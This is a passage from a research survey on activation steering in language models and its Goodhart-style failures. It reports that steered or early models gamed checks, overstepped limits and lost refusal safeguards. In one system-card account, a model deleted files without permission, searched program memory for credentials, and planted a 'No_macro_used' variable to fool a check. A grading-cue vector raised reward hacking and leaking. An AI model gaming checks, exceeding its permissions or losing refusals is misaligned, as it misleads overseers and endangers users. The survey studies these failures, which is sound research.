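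The formulas fit the data closely, as measured by R², the share of the variation that a curve explains. For steering vectors, R² ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and from 0.97 to 0.99 for utility. Across all three methods, most values exceeded 0.95, and the lowest was 0.83.

But these curves are flexible. Counting both signs of α, the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and the utility formula has eight. The exponent p alone can change what happens at high strength, as these values for k = 2, L = 4 and the other constants at zero show:

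| α | Preference, p = 0.25 | Preference, p = 0.5 | Preference, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 12.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Preference rises forever if p is below one half, levels off if p is exactly one half, and rises and then collapses if p is above one half. The first case contradicts the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved. A good fit is therefore little evidence of why preference stops rising.

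Xu and colleagues also fitted the curves on training questions and used them, unchanged, to predict results on the test questions. For steering vectors, the utility curves predicted well, with R² of at least 0.96 in all but one case. The preference curves were less accurate, with R² usually between 0.65 and 0.99. For the difference-of-means vector on Gemma's psychopathy questions, R² was −0.14, which is worse than guessing the average. Some of the curves for local fine-tuning did much worse, with R² as low as −12. The AxBench test sets had only eight questions per concept, which may account for some of these failures.

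The similarity that Xu and colleagues found between steering and training is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show that steering harder resembles optimizing harder. In all three methods, α multiplies a finished update. Setting α = 5 for a LoRA correction applies five times the change that training found, with no further training or scoring. In the reward-model experiments, more pressure means choosing from more samples or training for more steps against the proxy. Xu and colleagues therefore showed only that exaggerating a fixed change has similar effects, whichever method produced the change.

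### Which score keeps rising

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold reward began to fall. Whether steering shows the same pattern depends on which quantity counts as the proxy.

The projection rises without limit only because the program adds to it directly. Even at ordinary strengths, it is not a very good guide to whether steering succeeds. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an activation's position along the steering direction predicts whether steering worked on that example. Position predicted success on multiple-choice questions for behaviours whose positive and negative examples separate well, but in free-form answers the prediction was inconsistent across behaviours and models.

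The trait score is the closer match to a reward model's score, because both rate the model's output. But the trait score eventually fell for most of the behaviours Bas and Novak tested, and the preference log-odds Xu and colleagues measured flattened. A judge's score kept rising only in some settings, such as AxBench's later layers.

On a graph of gold reward against proxy score, a reward-model curve rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. A typical steering curve, plotting some rating of overall quality against the trait score, would start out the same way. But once the text began to collapse, the trait score would fall too, so the curve would double back to the left.

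Steering curves therefore resemble reward-model curves most closely at moderate strengths. In that range, as in Bas and Novak's sweep, the trait score can still rise while coherence and relevance fall, so the proxy diverges from at least part of the target. At higher strengths, steering seems to fail differently. It often produces text that scores badly on every measure, including the trait, whereas the bad answers produced by over-optimizing against a reward model still receive high reward.

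### Would any dose produce a hump?

The two kinds of curve may share a hump only because a benefit that grows steadily, combined with a cost that starts small and accelerates, is best at a middle amount. Turning up an amplifier has the same effect, since too much volume distorts the sound. The best-of-n formula, R = a·d − b·d², also has this form, with a linear benefit and a quadratic cost.

Under the independence assumption, steering is this kind of dose. The probability of a competent answer that shows the concept is the product of utility (the probability of a useful answer) and preference (the probability of the concept). Suppose that as α rises, preference goes from 10% to 50%, 90% and 95%, while utility goes from 90% to 85%, 60% and 10%. The product rises from 9% to 43% and 54%, then falls to about 10%, even though more of the trait never makes an answer worse. The fall comes entirely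 from damage that happens to grow with the dose.

The objection fails for reward models, because optimizing against them does not automatically produce a hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers a proxy that always equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives the wrong scores but ranks answers correctly, so best-of-n cannot produce a systematic decline with it, however many samples it draws. A decline requires errors that favour the answers being selected. General damage to the language model also cannot explain why, with the same language model, the gold reward fell more slowly when the proxy was larger.

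Even a flawless steering vector would eventually produce a curve that rises and then falls, because the output no longer depends on the prompt once α is large enough. This shape is therefore almost no evidence of a flawed proxy in a steering sweep, though it is good evidence of one in a best-of-n experiment.

Better evidence would come from varying the vector's accuracy while holding its general disturbance fixed, and seeing whether the peak moves. Xu and colleagues partly do this with SPLIT, a training method that widens the gap between the two prepared answers while keeping both likely. On Gemma, its vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on AxBench's combined measure, compared with 1.06 for a difference of means. So the choice of vector matters a lot, as the choice of reward model does. But SPLIT also trains the vector to preserve ordinary answers, so its vectors may have scored higher because they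 do less damage rather than because they represent the concept better.

### The missing experiment

The ideal steering curve would use the reward-model axes, with the KL divergence of whole answers on the horizontal axis and both a proxy score and an independent gold score on the vertical axis. No published study of fixed steering in language models appears to contain one. Such records do exist for reinforcement learning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports three early checkpoints of a legal reasoning model. As the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.007, the proxy reward improved from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%.

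Several steering studies include part of what this comparison needs, but they most often use KL only as an upper limit. Azizi and colleagues chose a strength that kept KL below a fixed limit, and *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes a system that picks the largest candidate strength whose effect on the next token stays under a threshold. These limits protect the output but, by design, avoid the region where the curve would turn down.

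Other researchers compare methods at a single KL value. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) uses a target KL of 0.1 in a small grid world where an agent can reach its goal by either of two routes. The unmodified agent took the upper route 43% of the time. A steering vector raised this to 80%, full fine-tuning to 83%, and two lighter forms of training to 75% and 77%. Steering and training therefore had similar effects at equal KL, but the agent was not a language model, and the experiment had no gold score that could diverge from the proxy.

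In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) come closest to reporting both scores at a known KL. They steered language models to stop agreeing with users who state something false, and adjusted every vector until its KL on unrelated prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. Automatic scores for standing up to a mistaken user rose in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Three people then rated the models' free-form answers. The share that gave the correct fact to a mistaken user rose by 17 percentage points for DeepSeek but by less than 2 for Qwen, too little to distinguish from no change. So the automatic score was misleading for Qwen even under weak steering. But they tested only one KL level, so their results don't show how either score changes as KL rises.

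Among the studies that vary the strength, the one by Taimeskhanov and colleagues has a proxy (the judged presence of a concept) and an approximate horizontal axis (the rise in cross-entropy, which is roughly a KL divergence), but no gold score. Herbster and colleagues calculated how improbable each steered reply was under the unsteered model, which is half of what a KL estimate needs. However, they gave the unsteered model better instructions than the steered one, so the result measures distance from a well-behaved model rather than from the original.

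Entesari and colleagues report reward and KL together, but they search for a separate vector for each prompt. They report the reward of the best answer found during the search but the KL of the final steered model, so the two are not measured on the same set of answers. They also used the same reward model to guide the search and to score the answers.

A proper test would take one model, one trait and one fixed vector, and sweep α from zero until the text collapses. At each strength, the steered model would answer a few hundred prompts, and the KL of whole answers would be roughly

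KL ≈ average of [log π_α(y) − log π₀(y)]

over the answers y that the steered model actually writes, where π_α is the steered model and π₀ the original. This requires only that the original model read each answer once and compute its probability. The order of the two models matters. Azizi and colleagues and Luo and colleagues measured the divergence of the original from the steered model, while the reward-model graphs use the reverse. The two nearly agree for weak steering but drift apart later. In the three-word example with "yippee", they are 3.2 and 3.9 at α = 3.

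One judge would rate each answer for the trait, and that rating would be the proxy. People, or at least a judge from a different model family, would provide the gold score by rating how well the answer serves the person who asked. Another coherence rating would not work as the gold score, because the cheerful letter of condolence would score well on it.

The same trait judge should also be the reward in a best-of-n experiment on the same model and prompts. Best-of-n covers only the low end of the KL range, because the KL of steering adds up over the tokens of an answer. Comparing stronger steering would also require training the model against the trait judge with reinforcement learning.

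If the gold score fell under all three methods while the trait score kept rising, the methods would resemble each other in more than the shape of their curves. If the two scores diverged under reinforcement learning but fell together under steering at a similar KL, steering would probably be failing for another reason. Because Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn against using KL to compare different methods, the researchers should also plot the gold score against the trait score. That plot would make it easy to see if the steering curve doubles back because both scores fall.

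## Failures that a rising trait score conceals

Steering can do harm that is much harder to notice than repeated syllables, because the text still reads well and the trait score is as high as the operator hoped. Researchers have found such harm by measuring what a trait score leaves out, such as how steering affects the output for individual inputs, whether answers are correct, and whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Some of these failures fit Goodhart's law closely, while others look like ordinary damage that the chosen tests missed.

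### Directions that detect a trait but suppress it

Researchers usually build a steering vector on the assumption that a direction which identifies a trait will also produce it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that have the opposite effect. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Each head has its own output vector, so one can compute a difference of means for a single head just as for the residual stream.

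The researchers calculated an AUC for each head, which is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the trait has a higher projection than a randomly chosen text without it. They then steered the most accurate heads one at a time in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested five traits, including wealth-seeking and truthfulness, at more than 40 strengths, and discarded any strength that degraded the output. One head in Qwen 2.5 14B identified wealth-seeking answers with an AUC of 0.97. Steering along its direction nevertheless made the model favour such answers less, and this effect grew steadily with the steering strength α.

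Torop and colleagues found three of these inverted vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and trait. Because they searched for the most strongly inverted heads, the 45 examples show that inversion occurs but not how common it is.

People who have just taken cough medicine cough more than other people, even though the medicine reduces coughing. Similarly, a head might become active when a trait appears because its output helps reduce the trait. That would explain the inversion, but Torop and colleagues did not establish the cause.

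If the projection is the proxy, this is causal Goodhart in the strict sense, and a severe case, because raising the proxy lowers the goal rather than leaving it unchanged. Extremal Goodhart is a poor explanation, because the goal falls even at steering strengths that leave the output intact. The failure doesn't show in the steered head's own projection, which rises by construction.

If the proxy is the trait score, however, a vector with the wrong sign lowers it, and anyone who checks the score can see the error. The error is harder to see when a program steers many heads at once. Inference-Time Intervention, an established method, picks the heads with the highest AUC and pushes all of them towards the trait. If most of the heads help and a few hinder, the trait score may still rise, and the rise conceals that some of the pushes cancel out.

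The projection at an inverted head is misleading, but Torop and colleagues found that projections in later heads can be used to detect the inversion without generating any text. Pushing an ordinary head towards the trait tended to raise those later projections, while pushing an inverted head tended to lower them. The sign of the average change distinguished inverted vectors from ordinary ones in 82% of cases. Reversing the push on the flagged heads improved Inference-Time Intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

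### Inputs that respond the wrong way

A steering vector can also shift behaviour in the intended direction on average but in the opposite direction on particular prompts. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to analyse how much the effect varies between examples. According to Torop and colleagues' summary of that work, steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour on between 3% and 50% of inputs in some combinations of model, dataset and layer.

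A rising average can hide inputs that steering moves away from the trait. If 70 of 100 inputs move two points towards the trait and 30 move one point away from it, the mean rises by 1.1 points. If doubling the steering strength α doubles every shift, the mean rises by 2.2 points, while the 30 inputs move two points away from the trait.

Tan and colleagues found that the variation depends on the dataset as well as the model. They also found that vectors carry over less well to new settings when the model does not normally show the intended behaviour. Unfortunately, people often use steering to produce such behaviour.

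The steering vector here is the average of the differences between paired training examples. Braun found that steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in more similar directions. If one pair differs by (5, 0) and another by (−2, 1), the average is (1.5, 0.5). Its dot product with the second difference is −2.5, so the vector points away from that difference.

Changing the prompts used to build the vector did not fix the problem. Braun's seven types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours. If so, the vector is a poor proxy for those behaviours at any strength, and steering harder only makes the error more visible.

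The inverted vectors separate their examples extremely well. This is compatible with Braun's finding that clean separation goes with reliable steering, partly because Braun steered whole layers while Torop and colleagues steered single heads. Clean separation may also make the response more consistent without guaranteeing its direction. Researchers who report only the mean will miss opposite responses, but if they already have a score for each input, they can easily count how many moved the wrong way.

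### Wrong answers and broken text

Most trait judges do not check whether an answer is right. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) checked accuracy as well when they tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, and the tool selects a set of internal features and adjusts their activity, much as Anthropic turned up a single feature for Golden Gate Claude. The researchers tested 14 behaviours, from humorous to professional, on 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. The models were required to reason in writing before choosing an answer, and GPT-4o-mini rated that reasoning for the behaviour and for coherence on five-point scales.

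| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, steered | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, steered | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

An operator who saw only the behaviour score would have preferred steering, even though it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. Falling coherence gave some sign of this loss, since incoherent answers were much more often wrong. Sprejer and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark its choice properly, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from malformed answers.

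Accuracy tended to fall most when steering changed the target behaviour most. On the smaller model, it fell to 32% when steering towards humour and to 25% when steering towards an educational style, about the same as guessing among four options. It was still 61% when steering towards concise answers. This comparison between behaviours does not show that damage grows with steering strength, because Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength.

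It also does not show why accuracy fell. Prompting for the same behaviours did not reduce accuracy overall, so humour and correct reasoning are probably not in conflict. The vector may contain unrelated content, or adding it may disrupt the model more generally.

MMLU can also miss the damage entirely. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate ones. Coherence collapsed as steering grew stronger, and sooner when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. For five of the six personas, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. Perplexity showed no clear relationship with coherence. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at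 lower strengths.

MMLU fell far in one study and barely moved in the other. This may be partly because the model had to write different amounts of text, though the studies also used different steering methods and strengths. Sprejer and colleagues required written reasoning, which gave the steered model many tokens in which to go wrong, while MMLU usually requires only the letter of an answer. Perplexity has a different weakness, because repetitive text is often easy for a language model to predict and can therefore score well. A reader would have spotted the collapse at once, but researchers commonly use tests like these to check whether steering has harmed a model.

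Izawa and colleagues think the cause lies in the residual stream, where steering may also amplify material unrelated to the persona. They identified three attention heads in a single layer of each model that contributed most to the personas, and steered only those. They compared methods by the average trait score attainable while coherence stayed at 80 or above, both out of 100. For humour on Qwen, this score rose from 17.8 with steering at the usual place in the residual stream to 60.7 with the three heads. Steering the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons.

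If humour itself had made the text worse, the text should have been worse wherever the vector was added. The improvement therefore suggests that something else about the steering caused the damage, though it does not establish what.

### Spillover onto other values and skills

The vectors for different traits often overlap, so pushing on one trait can move another. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) used questions about climate change to study vectors for factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. After scaling the vectors to length 1, they found that the dot product of any two was typically between 0.7 and 0.85. If the dot product is 0.8, a push along the social justice vector that raises the projection on it by 1 also raises the projection on the technology and economics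 vector by 0.8. Doubling the steering strength α doubles both increases, so steering harder does not make the push more selective.

Their correction subtracts the overlap. For two vectors d₁ and d₂ with an overlap of 0.8, it adds

2.78·d₁ − 2.22·d₂

which has a projection of 1 on d₁ and 0 on d₂. This combination is 1.67 times as long as d₁, so the greater precision comes with a larger disturbance to the activation.

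Pan and colleagues tested the effect on the text by having a judge model compare steered and unsteered answers to 200 questions and choose the one that emphasized a particular value more. A result of 50% means no change. On Llama-3.2-3B, answers produced with ordinary steering won 55.2% of comparisons on the intended value and 49.4% on the other three values. With the correction, the figures were 56.8% and 42.9%. The net effect, the difference between the two figures, rose from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points.

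Pan and colleagues describe the spillover from ordinary steering as substantial, but 49.4% means that the other values did not rise on average. Most of the improvement came from pushing those values down. Their evidence for spillover is stronger with larger sets of 8 or 10 values, where ordinary steering raised the others more than the intended one, giving net effects of −3.5 and −3.4 points. A large overlap between vectors is therefore a warning of spillover, but it does not reliably predict how much will appear in the text.

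They also trained classifiers to detect each value and found that the classifiers' directions were almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means vectors. They conclude that the directions that detect a value are not the ones that steer it. Their results are less clear-cut, since steering along the classifiers' directions won 55.5% of comparisons on the intended value, about as many as ordinary steering did.

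*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest search for side effects. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures. It measures the strength of the concept, but also fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following, social bias, truthfulness and refusals, as well as how well each method carries over to other languages and how much training data it needs. The paper applies the suite to 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

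The concept score and the average side effect generally rose with steering strength. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also causing more side effects. This was true even of methods that beat prompting on AxBench's combined score, which measures only concept expression, relevance and fluency. The most effective method on the larger model raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2 but lost an average of 0.12 across eleven other measures, each rescaled to a common range.

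Weak steering sometimes improved a measure it wasn't meant to change. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, the improvement disappeared or the measure got worse. A general disturbance should do similar harm in either direction, so this difference is good evidence that at least some side effects come from what the vector encodes.

The clearest example of a trait score concealing damage came from changing the language of the prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with difference-of-means vectors raised the concept score by 0.31 out of 2 for English prompts, and by the same amount on average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. But relevance to the instruction fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others. Judged by the concept score alone, the vectors would have seemed to work equally well in all five languages.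 Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods compared, and fluency fell more for 9.

### Safety losses from harmless aims

Developers often want a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, or to format its output so that other software can read it. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built a vector for each aim from harmless examples and tested both on three chat models. Both vectors worked by the intended measures. The share of harmless requests that Gemma-7B refused fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of Llama-2-7B's answers in valid JSON, a common data format, rose from 61% to 74%.

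The steered models also answered harmful requests more often, even plainly worded ones, and became easier to jailbreak. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports similar safety losses from vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues built the vector for reducing refusals from the difference between refusing a harmless request and complying with it. Those examples don't distinguish needless refusals from justified ones, so the vector can weaken both. The fault in the formatting vector is more surprising, because its examples had nothing to do with refusal. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors moved the model's activations on harmful requests towards those on harmless ones.

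This looks much more like a Goodhart-style failure than collapsed text does. The number of needless refusals is a proxy for helpfulness, and it fell while something else the developer wanted got worse. The answers remained readable, so neither the refusal rate nor a coherence rating would have revealed the problem. But the content of the vectors may not fully explain the loss, because earlier work cited by Xiong and colleagues found that even random directions can weaken a model's safeguards. Xiong and colleagues also compared steered models only with unsteered ones, so it is unclear how the loss grows with steering strength.

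A standard safety test on the steered model would have found the problem. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating such tests whenever a developer changes the vector, layer or strength. In a preliminary trial, they also reduced the loss by including harmful requests in the examples used to build the vector.

### Steering towards automated grading

A 2026 forum post, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, describes a vector built for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one stated that a script would check the answer and the other that a person would evaluate it. Neither mentioned harm or honesty, so the vector's effects on alignment would have been hard to guess from these examples.

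Steering towards the script made the model more likely to cause a person's death in one simulated scenario and to leak confidential material in another. It also made the model seek more power in text-based adventure games and give more false answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Steering towards the human evaluator mostly had the opposite effects.

The results were less uniform than the paper's title suggests. Steering towards the script slightly improved behaviour in a blackmail scenario and reduced deception and manipulation in the adventure games. It had no clear effect on refusals of harmful requests. Steering towards the human evaluator made the model flatter users more.

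A developer who tested only the model's abilities would have noticed little. Steering in either direction slightly reduced accuracy in a mathematics competition, and programming test scores did not differ significantly between the two directions.

A reader commenting on the post pointed out that the prompts changed both who evaluated the answer and whether it would earn credit for being exactly correct or for its overall quality. The reader built a separate vector for each difference, removed the overlap between them, and repeated some of the tests. In each cell of this table, the first number is the result of steering towards the human or overall quality, and the second is the result of steering towards the machine or correctness. A larger gap in the fourth column means the model does more to satisfy the stated grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

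| Vector | Causes a death, α = ±0.1 | Leaks material, α = ±0.1 | Reward-hacking gap, α = ±0.3 | TruthfulQA accuracy, α = ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% / 88% | 72% / 88% | 5 / 32 | 88.1% / 79.6% |
| Machine or human only | 72% / 72% | 72% / 72% | 8 / 30 | 87.6% / 83.2% |
| Correctness or quality only | 56% / 78% | 50% / 92% | 11 / 16 | 86.3% / 82.5% |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 78% / 62% | 17 / 14 | 85.3% / 85.7% |

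The original vector therefore combined two parts with different effects. The part representing the difference between correctness and quality led to the harmful choices in the simulated scenarios, while the part representing the difference between machine and human was mainly responsible for reward hacking. Both parts lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA. The reader also found that the original vector was almost perpendicular to one that contrasts ruthless and ethical behaviour, so the harm did not come from an obviously malicious component.

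The simulated scenarios are fragile evidence, however. At a strength of 0.3, even the random vector produced a leaking rate of 94% in one direction and 48% in the other. The results for reward hacking and truthfulness are more convincing because the random vector barely affected them.

### Unexpected effects in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic found similar surprises in a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's April 2026 system card, which reports on its behaviour and safety tests, describes an early version that sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files, without permission while programming. Researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and had steered versions of the model continue them.

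Steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards perfectionist, cautious or analytical personas, had the opposite effect. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it deliberate first. In unsteered transcripts, too, activity along the positive-emotion vectors tended to be higher before destructive actions, so steering seems to have exaggerated an existing link. Someone who steered for a calmer tone and rated only the tone could miss destructive actions such as deleting files.

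Another surprise involved a feature that is active when the model handles unsafe or risky code. In one session, the model had searched a running program's memory for login credentials it lacked. Strongly amplifying the feature suppressed this search because the model refused the task as unsafe. Turning the feature down also suppressed it, because the model carried on by ordinary means without considering a memory search. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths.

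Anthropic's explanation is that the feature encodes both the risky action and a sense that the action is wrong. Different parts of a mixed direction like this dominate at different strengths, so a behaviour can rise and then fall as steering gets stronger, even though the model is undamaged. The rise and fall happened well below the strengths that made the text incoherent, so a coherence rating would not have distinguished one from the other.

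In the steering experiments, the wrong answers, the deleted files and the answers to harmful requests were all in plain view, and a researcher could miss them only by measuring something else. The system card describes something closer to a model hiding its failures in a training transcript without steering. The model was told to complete a task without macros, small programs that automate steps. It used them anyway and defined an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True", apparently to fool an automatic check.

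## When the vector or its strength is chosen by its score

A steering vector computed as a difference of means can have unintended effects, but it isn't chosen for its score. Sometimes, though, someone tries many vectors or strengths and keeps whichever scores highest. Some candidates score well for a bad reason, such as a weakness in the judge, and selection tends to keep those too. The more candidates someone tries, the more closely steering resembles optimization against a reward model.

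| How the vector is chosen | What the search can change | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Nothing | Nothing |
| Best strength or layer, by a judge | One or two numbers, or a choice from a list of vectors | The steered model's answers to a set of prompts |
| Gradient descent | Every number in one vector | Another model's reading of the vector, or the probability of chosen sentences |
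| Search against a reward model for each prompt | A separate vector for every token of the answer | Whole answers to that prompt |

Many 8-billion-parameter models have activations of 4,096 numbers, so a search for a separate vector for each of 128 tokens has more than half a million numbers to adjust. Most research on fixed steering belongs in the second row because researchers usually tune the strength.

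### Choosing features and strengths with a judge

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that training GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, led it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. To find out why, they searched for features inside the model that make it behave maliciously. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few active features from a list of 2.1 million. Each feature has its own direction, which can serve as a steering vector.

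They ranked the features by how much more active each became after the bad training, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most malicious answers. For each of these they tried 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75, and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features. Throughout, a GPT-4o grader scored the answers to 44 prompts.

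Any procedure that picks the highest score favours candidates that scored well by luck, an effect called regressional Goodhart. If the scores of 1,000 features were pure noise, the highest would still be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.7 for the best of 15. But luck is an unlikely explanation for these ten features, because subtracting them also reduced malicious answers in the models that had received the bad training.

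The 10% limit favours features whose damage appears as incoherence only at high strength. Suppose one vector adds 10 points of trait score per unit of strength and reaches the limit at α = 4, while another adds 6 points per unit and reaches the limit at α = 10. The first ends with 40 points and the second with 60, so the second is chosen, although it is applied at a much higher strength. If that strength also makes the model worse at arithmetic, the limit does not prevent this.

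A coherence limit also excludes collapsed text but not caricature. Six of the ten winning features were related to sarcasm, satire or something similar. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, the steered model answered "unlimited control over the lives of all people". A grader looking for malicious intent would score that answer very high.

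The search may still have found part of the actual cause, because models trained on obviously bad advice also gave more satirical answers, and one of the sarcasm features was more active in them. Wang and colleagues were looking for causes of bad behaviour, and an exaggerated effect is useful for that. A developer who used the same procedure to make an assistant more cheerful would have more reason to worry about exaggeration.

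Picking the best of many settings by score is best-of-n applied to vectors instead of answers. The conditions Khalaf and colleagues derived for best-of-n should therefore apply here too, and choosing by score will backfire if true quality declines among the highest-scoring settings. A search over 15 strengths of one vector is unlikely to find a region where this happens unless the region is large.

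### Training a vector against another model's reading

Gradient descent can find directions that nobody would have listed as candidates. The forum post *Dreaming Vectors* (2026) describes a 20-hour project that used it on an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in plain language. The oracle's developers had fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 9B to answer questions about Gemma's own activations.

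To find a vector for birds, the author asked the oracle what group of animals the model was thinking about. Starting from random noise, gradient descent then adjusted a vector v to reduce

loss = max(0, −log P("Bird") − 0.01) + 5(|v| − 1)²

where P("Bird") is the probability that the oracle gives that answer. The first term reaches zero once the probability exceeds 99%, and the second keeps the length of v close to 1. The search did not check what Gemma would write with the vector added. The oracle's confidence was thus the proxy, and a change in Gemma's behaviour was the target.

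The author then multiplied v by 300, added it at layer 21, and asked Gemma to name five animals. Steering raised both the proxy and the target. Gemma listed elephant, giraffe, dolphin, tiger and penguin without steering, and sparrow, robin, blue jay, cardinal and wren with it.

A second search, which also penalized changes to Gemma's final-layer activations on neutral prompts, found a vector that scored equally well with the oracle but produced no birds. At 300 and 500, the steered model listed dogs, cats and other mammals. At 1,000, it repeated a phrase about domesticated animals. All three attempts gave the same result. This matches causal Goodhart, since the proxy was almost at its maximum and the target had not changed.

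The author designed the second search to produce such a failure, so it shows that misleading vectors exist but not that an ordinary search would find one. But the ordinary search was also unreliable. The author roughly estimates that most examples showed the intended effect about 40% of the time. A vector for owls never worked. A vector for "the user is a man" had the right effect only when subtracted, like the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found in attention heads. Another vector for the same idea made Gemma list men's clothing in Dutch, which nothing in the loss penalized.

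Nearly all the trained vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.05 to difference-of-means vectors for the same concepts. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Two random directions in Gemma's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the resemblance was very weak. Yet the oracle also accepted the difference-of-means vectors. Very different directions can therefore get almost perfect scores, and searching by score does not favor the one that works.

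The vector might also simply steer the oracle into outputting "Bird", without the oracle interpreting it, because the oracle is a modified copy of Gemma and receives the vector through one of its own early layers. The author doubted that this happened but did not have time to test it.

A search can instead score text, which is closer to behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) freezes the model and trains only the steering vector. The training lowers the probability of sentences in which the model commits to cheating on a task, and raises the probability of short alternatives in which it declines to cheat and commits to an honest solution. A vector could still make the model more likely to promise an honest solution without changing the work that follows.

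### Steering each prompt towards a reward

The search for how to steer can also start over with each prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong et al., 2024) presents RE-Control, an early method of this kind, which treats the language model as a system that a controller can correct while it runs.

RE-Control first has the model answer many prompts and a reward model score the finished answers. It then trains a small value network V to predict that final score from the activation at any point in the answer. When the model later answers a new prompt, RE-Control repeats this step before each token:

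u ← u + η∇V(h + u)

Here h is the activation, u is the vector added to it, η is the step size, and ∇V is the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest. The program finds a separate u for each token by gradient ascent on the value network's prediction.

The value network is a second proxy, since it stands in for the reward model, which itself stands in for people's preferences. It was trained on unsteered text, so its predictions may be wrong for steered activations. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) varied the step size and the number of steps in *Pref-CTRL*, an extension of RE-Control. The average reward was highest at a step size of about 0.5 with 100 steps per token, and larger values of either lowered it, though not drastically near the peak. The paper does not report the value network's predictions, so we can't tell whether those kept rising as the reward fell or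 the larger steps overshot.

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, removed the value network. Their method, AISP, adds vectors just before the output layer and works in rounds:

1. It draws 32 sequences of random noise, with a separate noise vector for every token, and adds each sequence to the model's activations to produce 32 answers.
2. A reward model scores the answers.
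3. AISP averages the noise sequences, giving much more weight to those behind high-scoring answers.
4. It draws the next round's noise around that average.

After 32 rounds, AISP returns the best of all 1,024 answers. The weight of an answer with reward r is proportional to exp(r/λ), apart from a correction that pulls the average back towards zero. At λ = 0.3, an answer that scores one point higher gets 28 times the weight. With a single round and λ close to zero, AISP becomes best-of-n on noisy answers. In later rounds it goes beyond best-of-n by searching for new answers near the ones that scored well.

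The correction is meant to limit reward hacking, but the settings that Kanai and colleagues chose reduce it to between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of its full strength. In a test on Llama-3-8B, three values of λ moved the model by KL divergences of 19, 91 and 141, with rewards of −2.12, −2.13 and −2.15. Most of the extra divergence therefore brought no gain even in the reward model's score.

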